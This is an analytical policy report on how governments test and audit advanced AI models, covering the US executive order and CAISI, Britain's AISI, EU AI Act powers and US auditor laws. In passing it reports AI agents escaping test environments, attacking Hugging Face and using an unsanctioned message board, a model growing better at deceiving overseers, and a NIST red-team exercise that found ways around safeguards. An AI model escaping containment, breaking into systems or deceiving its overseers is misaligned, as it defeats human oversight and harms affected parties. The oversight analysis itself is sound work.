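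White House officials had been considering a more regular system since the spring. Under one option, the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Cyber Director and the director of national intelligence would be in charge of reviews, according to a New York Times report cited by Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

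The order Trump signed on 2 June is much weaker. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. An abandoned May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in the testing framework authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

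The order applies only to models above a capability threshold that the NSA sets with a classified benchmark, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains. David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI, said the order was meant for models with a marked jump in hacking ability. If he is right, a model that became much better at deceiving its overseers but no better at hacking could escape review. Confidentiality and nondisclosure rules cover the testing, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

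Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response. The force soon announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). This duty would go beyond the June order but would not give CAISI the right to test models.

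### Independence from government

A publicly funded evaluator doesn't rely on a company's fees, but politicians control its budget, its appointments and sometimes its reports. One American example predates the present disputes. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Virginia, in an exercise run by a NIST programme separate from the AI Safety Institute. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for example, would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati. NIST never released the report, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

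The reason the report went unpublished is uncertain. Several unnamed people told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, the officials were guessing what the new administration would dislike. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so outsiders cannot rule out a more ordinary explanation, such as a disagreement about the report's quality.

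When the institute was renamed in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main job stayed much the same. Lutnick's department added the assessment of foreign AI systems and of international competition to the institute's work. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* mentions a WIRED report that staff were told to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

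Interference in 2026 was more direct. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the executive order into effect, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Their account of who gave the instruction is unconfirmed, but the centre did stop publishing them, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

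The Associated Press also reported in November, citing two anonymous former officials, that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some people think the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money. It could also let political staff tone down a finding before anyone else saw it, and with publication halted, there would be no earlier version to compare it with.

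British ministers have also redirected their institute. When they renamed it in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same statement promoted a new agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow, so the government was courting a company whose models its institute tests. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI has continued to publish, but it can do so only while ministers allow it.

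### Whether access should be compulsory

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would write CAISI's duties into statute and raise its funding to $20 million, but companies could still refuse to cooperate with the centre. Transformer argues that the bill would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to get rid of.

In June, OpenAI called for CAISI testing of the most powerful models to be legally required before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that this would suit large, rich companies and might keep cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI's motives don't make the proposal a bad one. A legal duty would address companies refusing to submit models and, if it set a minimum period, submitting them late. Hatheway argues more broadly that voluntary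 arrangements leave public safety dependent on which executive is in charge, and that a review that cannot have consequences is not real oversight.

Opponents of compulsion mostly worry about delay. Trump had feared that the May draft would make American companies lose their lead over China, and Sacks praised the shorter review because companies could comply without postponing a launch. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that a government with a say in who gets early access could use that power against companies it is in dispute with. He was discussing a voluntary scheme, and compulsory powers without clear limits would increase the risk.

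Voluntary access may also be fuller, since a company under a legal duty might hand over only what the statute lists. AISI considers the science too young for a test to certify a model as safe. That is a good reason not to give an institute a veto over releases yet, but a weak reason to let companies refuse testing. The European Commission already has compulsory powers.

Britain has a further difficulty because the leading developers are American. Parliament could require a test before a model goes on sale in Britain. In September, such a law would have imposed a duty on Anthropic that conflicted with a White House request, and the company might have kept the model out of Britain. Narayan said in August that he would consider regulation to force testing if that became the right tool, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

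His October proposals did not go that far. The government would amend a cyber security bill so that organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The October budget gave AISI another £120 million. It also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

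*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how nine other industries divide evaluation between public and private bodies. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical testing, especially where it needs grey-box or white-box access, because the information is sensitive and companies' claims are expensive to verify. Private firms under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security more efficiently. The institutes are now better known for testing models from the outside, with safeguards removed, which is closer to the work the study would leave to private firms.

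Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of evaluators, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences, and that the number should grow with the industry's size, risks and concentration. They estimate this by analogy, and AI testing may need fewer people if more of it can be automated. Even so, an American centre of about 30 people is several times too small by their estimate, while AISI, in a smaller country, is much closer. Stein and colleagues also say that public evaluators need extensive access to models and facilities, which neither institute can get by hiring.

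## The European Commission's power to demand information and test models

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the European Commission has the legal power to order an AI company to hand over information or open a model for testing, and to fine a company that refuses. These powers come from the EU AI Act and cover providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that develop models capable of a wide range of tasks and supply them in the EU, wherever they are based. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, carries out most of this enforcement work.

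Providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

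Until August, the Commission could test models only if their developers offered access, as is still the case for the British and American institutes. In May, OpenAI offered it access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### Articles 90 to 94

A case can start with a warning from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, though the Commission can also act without one. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. An alert needs a simple majority of members, or 31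 of the 60, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission does not have to act on an alert.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

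The Commission sends these questions to the company, which chooses the employees who prepare the answer. The Commission could ask OpenAI what warnings its engineers gave before the Hugging Face attack, but it could not use Article 91 to summon one of those engineers and hear the answer without going through the company's lawyers.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model for either of two purposes:

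- To check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This applies to any general-purpose model.
- To investigate systemic risks at EU level. This applies only to models with systemic risk, but the AI Office does not have to send an information request first.

The text names a panel alert as a particular reason for the second kind of evaluation but does not require one. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states but cannot veto the evaluation.

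Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint outside experts and to demand access beyond the public interface, expressly including source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its general duties, such as documentation. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's sale, or make the provider withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, a recall does not require such an evaluation, although it is a harsher measure. The Commission would still have to show that a recall was necessary and appropriate, which would be hard without test results.

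Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in an existing EU regulation on product checks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows. Under that regulation, an authority must give exact reasons for a decision and tell the company how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in an emergency it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

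Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the provider breaks the Act's rules, withholds or distorts information, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access to a model. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

### How deep the testing can go

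The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, which is known as white-box access. The regulation also allows "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", so the Commission can legally demand something close to the access that Altman promised and that OpenAI's embedded evaluators did not get.

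This employee-level access applies to the model and does not give the Commission a right to read staff messages or question staff in their offices. To obtain messages, it would have to rely on Article 91.

The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions, work out what the Commission suspected and train its next model to give better answers.

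The Commission may struggle to use this access. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when the figure came up in a parliamentary question, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. If it had nowhere safe to store a model's weights, it would gain little from ordering a provider to hand them over, though it could test the model on the provider's computers.

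Outside experts could make up for some of the shortage. They would work for the regulator, unlike the private auditors in some American laws and bills. The Commission can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or by ordinary procurement, and can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI company, and any contracts with the provider under investigation or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would plainly be a problem, but METR, Apollo and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI, so a strict reading would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. Whether the Commission can find enough testers will probably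 depend on how strictly it reads the rule.

The provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This high bar stops a company from delaying an evaluation by objecting to every expert the Commission picks.

No provision in Articles 90 to 94 requires the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds. The experts must keep confidential information secret, and the Commission generally cannot reveal business secrets from fining proceedings. It could still publish a summary.

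### One case from suspicion to fine

Suppose a company releases a model with systemic risk in the EU and reports that the model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid. Members of the scientific panel find evidence that it can.

1. **Alert.** The panel votes to alert the AI Office and sets out its reasons. The company has no formal right to object yet.
2. **Information request.** The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company explains its testing and safeguards. The Commission then demands the full test results by a set date. The company can ask for more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline.
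3. **Access decision.** The results are incomplete, so the AI Office consults the Board and the Commission adopts a decision demanding access to the weights. The company can object to the chosen experts. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but it must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.
4. **Corrective measures.** The evaluation confirms the danger, and the Commission tells the company to strengthen its safeguards. The company has a chance to respond first. It can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding by a decision that ends the matter.
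5. **Opening of proceedings.** If the company offers nothing adequate and ignores the measure, the Commission can open proceedings towards a fine.
6. **Preliminary findings.** The Commission sends the company its case. The company can see the documents the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed, while its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file. It has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.
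7. **Final decision.** The Commission either closes the case or imposes a fine.
8. **Appeal.** The company can go to the General Court, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A further appeal to the Court of Justice is possible on points of law.

The company's right to challenge the information request in step 2 is less clear. All Commission decisions under the Act are open to court review, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. But Article 91 calls a demand for information a request, while the implementing regulation calls a demand for access a decision. A court might first have to settle whether the request binds the company enough to count as a decision.

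The Commission directs the search for evidence, much as a judge does in an inquisitorial court, and then decides the case itself. The rights to reply and to appeal are the main protections if the Commission becomes too attached to its first suspicion.

The Commission could take years to impose a fine. It has five years from the end of the conduct, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years plus any time spent in court. If the model could help someone attack a power grid, a fine several years later would do little to reduce that danger.

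In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence that appears to show a breach. The Act's own articles on these powers do not mention interim measures, so a company might argue that the Commission cannot give itself such a power in a procedural regulation. No court has ruled on the point.

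### The first requests

The Commission used its powers within a month. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which seems to be when the Commission publicised them.

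Mondaq describes two sets of information requests from the Commission. In one, the Commission asked providers about the security of their models, their use of independent external evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, asking for those summaries and for details of how the companies comply with copyright law. The Commission did not name the recipients of either set, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

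The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks and uses formal powers when those aren't enough. It calls such talks its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Informal talks may get answers faster than a legal demand, but outsiders can't see what the companies said or what the AI Office accepted.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed this to journalists in Lisbon. The Commission was still analysing the answers to its August requests.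 Virkkunen said that a formal investigation was possible, but she did not announce one or mention any order for access to a model.

She also said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, yet the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She thought one reason was that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Fining a company for withholding information does not help if the company never had it, so the Commission would need the agents' records and enough staff to search them, as METR and Redwood did.

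OpenAI may have a legal objection too. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. The Commission could reply that some agents ran on a model already available to the public, and that breaking into another company goes beyond testing. It could also ask what the attack revealed about the safety of OpenAI's released models. But its authority is clearest over models that a company sells.

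### When the Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators

The AI Act requires providers of very capable models to evaluate them but lets them do so internally, although Virkkunen described testing by external experts as an obligation under the Act. The firm commitment to use external evaluators is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can choose another way to show that they comply with the Act.

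A company that signs the chapter promises to have independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to its own testing, though the Code allows two exceptions. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed for the risk in question. The company has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that could increase the risk. This could sensibly spare a small update from another full round of tests. It should rarely apply to a company's most capable new model, which will usually score higher than the last one.

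The second exception applies if the company searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. A company that finds nobody can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A search might fail because specialists are scarce, or because the company offered too little time or money.

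Either way, the company has to justify the lack of external testing in the report it sends to the AI Office. The Commission can then use Article 91 to ask whom the company approached and what terms it offered. This makes the exceptions harder to abuse than in a purely voluntary code.

Signatories also promise to give outside evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version, including its chain of thought, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting users' data and following the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The evaluators asked for similar protection in their open letter in September. The company still chooses the evaluators and can pay them.

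### What competition investigators can do

The Commission has investigated cartels and monopolies for decades, and its powers to do so are a useful comparison. Regulation 1/2003, the main EU law on enforcing competition rules, sets out these powers.

| Power | Competition cases | General-purpose models under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, by a simple request or a binding decision | Yes |
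| Enter business premises without notice | Yes | No |
| Enter a manager's home | Yes, with a national court's permission | No |
| Copy records and seal rooms during a visit | Yes | No |
| Question staff | Yes, during an inspection; other interviews need consent | No |
| Test the product | No specific power | Yes, including weights and source code |
| Maximum fine for withholding information | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
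| Maximum fine for breaking the main rules | 10% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Daily penalty for continued refusal | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Article 101 refers to such penalties but sets no rate |

The surprise inspection is the most important of the missing powers. A company that receives a written demand has time to decide how to interpret it, and the Commission has to trust that the company has found everything relevant. Inspectors who arrive without notice can search for themselves and ask staff what a document means. An inspection would probably reveal more than access to the model's weights about questions such as whether managers ignored a warning.

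CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that EU amendments in July 2026 allow the AI Office to carry out on-site inspections. A draft would have given it access to operators' "premises, documents, employees and data", according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. These powers appear to cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, but Articles 90 to 93 still provide no power to inspect the models themselves.

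The distinction may matter less in practice for a company like OpenAI. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. An inspection about ChatGPT could turn up documents about the model behind it. An inspection about a research model that no product uses would be harder to justify.

The Commission also cannot inspect offices outside the EU, such as those in San Francisco, but it may be able to demand records held there. In 2024 it inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under a separate EU law on foreign subsidies. Nuctech objected to handing over emails stored in China, but the president of the General Court refused to suspend the demand.

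### Orkem and forced confessions

Competition law also limits what the Commission can make a company say. In the 1980s, while investigating a suspected price-fixing cartel among plastics manufacturers, the Commission sent compulsory questions to Orkem, a French chemicals company. Orkem argued that it did not have to incriminate itself.

The Court of Justice limited the Commission's power to demand information in *Orkem v Commission* (1989). The Commission can compel a company to state facts and hand over documents, even if they help to prove that the company broke the law. But it cannot compel answers that would amount to admitting the breach, because the Commission has to prove the breach itself. The Court allowed questions about when meetings took place and who attended, but struck out questions that would have made Orkem acknowledge joining a price-fixing agreement.

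In an AI case, the Commission could ask OpenAI when its staff first saw agents using an unsanctioned message board, and demand the relevant logs. It could not demand an answer to "Why did you fail to control a systemic risk?", because OpenAI could not answer directly without admitting that it had failed.

Questions about facts are harder to separate from requests for a confession under the AI Act than in a cartel case, because an AI provider can break the law by failing to do something required rather than by doing something forbidden. If the Commission asks what the company did to reduce a known risk and the truthful answer is "nothing", a factual reply comes close to a confession. The Commission could avoid this difficulty by asking for the risk assessment itself, since it can demand existing documents. If the company cannot produce an assessment that the Act required it to write, the Commission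 can infer that the company did not write one.

The *Orkem* limit appears in the preamble to Regulation 1/2003 but not in Articles 90 to 94 of the AI Act. It probably applies under the Act anyway, because the Court based it on a company's general right to defend itself, not on wording specific to competition law. No court has yet ruled on the limit in a case under the AI Act.

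## American laws and bills on private AI auditors

American lawmakers have mostly preferred private auditors, with a government agency regulating the auditors or receiving their reports, whereas the European Commission can test a model with its own staff or with experts it appoints. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year. In September, California enacted two laws that regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require an annual audit and, for the largest developers, continuing assessment by an organisation with a federal licence.

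Under all four texts, the developer normally picks its own auditor, sometimes from a list that officials have approved.

### What each text requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July. Illinois followed California and New York in regulating large developers' safety practices, but also required an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

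All these laws rely on a "frontier AI framework", a document in which a developer describes how it assesses and reduces the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

California has two complementary laws, both dated 9 September. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants submit contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The law doesn't require the state to test their competence, and the register must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

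SB 813 adds a higher status, independent verification organisation (IVO), which the state can give to an auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. But the law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require a developer to hire an IVO or have an audit. The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It was still with two House committees on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the sponsors' text, would set up two kinds of outside examination. In an annual audit, a private firm would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. A licensed IVO would also examine each very large developer at least every six months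 to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

The table's Illinois column is based mainly on summaries by law firms and other organisations, and the Act's wording may be more detailed. A dash means the condition is unknown.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Law | Bill in committee | Bill in committee |
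| Which developers? | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Any that commissions a covered audit; the duties fall on the auditor | None; use is voluntary | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years |
| Who approves auditors? | – | The state registers them without vouching for them | The state designates IVOs | Nobody | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses IVOs |
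| Who selects and pays? | The developer retains the auditor | Left to the parties; the developer may pay | Left to the parties; the developer may pay market rates | The developer selects and may pay | The developer selects; the bill does not say who pays |
| What does independence require? | An independent third party | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing of one's own work | No operational or management dependence; pay cannot depend on results | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; pay cannot depend on results | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations |
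| What access must the developer give? | – | None | None | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same, on request |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's registration details | The state's criteria for IVOs | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report; officials can challenge redactions |
| Who enforces it? | State attorney general; up to $3 million per violation | State agency, which can remove an auditor or refer it to the attorney general | State agency, which can suspend or end a designation | US attorney general and participating states; up to $1 million a day per violation | The same |
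| When does it begin? | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first licence goes to an IVO with capacity |

Newly qualifying companies would have at least 90 days to comply with either FRONTIER Act duty.

The bill could also stop other states from adopting requirements like Illinois's. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the bill would prohibit states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk.

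### One developer's first Illinois audit

A developer that earns $2 billion in 2027 and sells access to one of the most capable models would be well over the Illinois revenue threshold. The law could cover it even without an office in the state, because it applies if only part of the work of developing, deploying or operating the model takes place there, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. No developer has been through this audit yet, so several points will depend on the Act's exact wording, the attorney general and early practice.

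The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit duty begins a year later. The duty to have a framework also begins then, so an auditor who arrived in January 2028 would find almost no record of compliance with the Illinois law, though the developer may have followed a similar framework in California. An audit at the end of that year would reveal much more. The developer needs to know whether it must finish its first audit during 2028 or only begin it.

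The developer chooses and hires an independent third party as its auditor. California may not have opened its register by then, so it may not be available for checking the firm's background. How much other business the auditor can do with the developer is unsettled. A ban on substantial commercial ties would probably exclude a firm with a sales partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic, but a ban on owning the client's shares would not.

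Lawyers differ on what the audit checks. Freeman Mathis & Gary say it checks whether the developer followed its own framework, while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) says it checks whether the developer complied with the Act. The second reading is broader because the Act requires developers to follow their frameworks and also imposes other duties, such as reporting serious incidents. An auditor using the narrower reading might never check whether the developer reported its incidents on time.

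Under either reading, the auditor does not assess whether the framework is adequate. A developer that promises to test every model for 20 days can fail its audit by testing one for 15, while a developer that promises only "appropriate testing" passes after five days. The rule could therefore reward vague promises, though publishing the frameworks lets outsiders see how vague they are.

The auditor asks for test results, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The audit's usefulness will depend on who decides which records are relevant, whether the auditor can speak to staff privately, and whether it can keep copies of documents. An auditor that can read a document but not copy it will have trouble defending its conclusions later.

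The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026). METR's autumn exercise at Anthropic showed that it matters a great deal who decides on the redactions. It also matters whether the state sees the full report, because if Illinois officials receive only a redacted copy, they will be no better placed than the public to judge what is missing.

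A bad audit result could lead to a lawsuit. A developer that fails to comply with its framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*. Private parties cannot sue under the Act. As in California's case against OpenAI, the total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations.

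### If the developer withholds a record

A law that requires an audit places a duty on the developer but does not necessarily give the auditor a way to enforce it. None of these laws and bills gives a private auditor compulsory powers, such as the right to issue subpoenas or take testimony under oath.

The laws and bills differ sharply in what an auditor can do if a developer refuses to hand over a document the auditor has heard about, such as a memo in which an engineer warned managers that agents were escaping from a test environment.

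California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. The auditor gives this report to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The state's complaints system accepts reports about misconduct by auditors, but not about misconduct by their clients. The auditor could refuse to sign or could resign, but neither would force the developer to hand over a withheld memo. SB 813 gives the auditor no further power.

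The FRONTIER Act's annual auditor would be in a better position. The developer would have to provide all records reasonably necessary for the audit, so withholding the memo could break the law. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could ask a court to order the developer to comply and to fine it for each day of refusal. But an attorney general would first have to learn of the refusal, and the bill gives this auditor no express right to report it to the government. The developer can also impose confidentiality requirements and ban note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must describe what information the auditor reviewed but, unlike the IVO's report, need not describe what the auditor requested and did not receive.

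An IVO would have three advantages over the annual auditor:

- It must describe any material limit on its access in a report that reaches the government and the developer at the same time.
- It may refer the refusal directly to the attorneys general.
- The developer's security rules must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

The IVO still depends on a prosecutor to act and a court to agree that the memo was reasonably necessary. The maximum fine for refusing all year would be $365 million. That is more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as very large, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue might accept the fine to withhold a damaging memo, though a court order would be harder to ignore.

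In Illinois, if the Act's access provision makes it a violation to withhold a relevant record from the auditor, the attorney general can act on that violation. The auditor could not sue under the Act, so it would have to persuade the state to act.

All of this assumes the auditor has heard of the memo. An auditor who hasn't would need to search the company's systems to find it. The FRONTIER Act lists "systems" and "personnel" among the things developers must open to auditors, so a court might read it to allow a search of internal messages. That would be more access than OpenAI's agreements give its embedded evaluators.

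An IVO has more leverage over models than over documents. If it decides that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. According to the sponsors' summary, the maximum penalty is $10 million a day for each violation of such an order. An IVO could not use this route just because it suspected that the missing memo concealed a danger; it would first have to conclude that the model posed such a risk.

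### Why lawmakers chose private auditors

Private auditors can start sooner than a state agency. METR, Apollo and similar organisations already have staff who know how to test the most capable models, while an Illinois agency would have to recruit such people on government pay. Private firms can also take on more work as the industry grows, without waiting for a legislature to raise a budget. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could hire specialists for part of an assessment, in biology for example, but would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

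The argument is convincing for the first year or two but less so after that. The specialised organisations are too small to do many thorough audits at once. Making audits compulsory creates demand immediately, but training auditors takes years. Some of the new supply will probably come from accounting and consulting firms, which are good at checking whether a company followed its procedures but have less experience testing models. California's AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who meet their profession's own standards as complying with its rules on independence.

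The government would also still need its own expertise if it used private auditors. Before granting an IVO licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the applicant's plan was adequate to keep the models it assessed acceptably safe, which the bill defines as protected enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill allows 180 days to write the licensing rules. Officials judging such a plan would need much the same knowledge as the people carrying it out, though the government would need far fewer experts than the auditors. The bill lets the Under Secretary consult expert panels, which would help.

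The definition is also hard for assessors to apply. METR and Apollo can test for dangerous behaviour, but they have no established method for estimating a model's total future benefits, let alone weighing them against a small chance of mass deaths. Two competent IVOs could therefore examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

Business opponents have focused on the lack of standards. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature", according to Citizen Portal, a site that reports on public meetings. She argued that without objective standards for judging auditors, a register would encourage poor audits and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses already rely on. The comparison supports Bennett's argument as much as his, because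 financial auditors work to detailed standards that AI auditors do not yet have.

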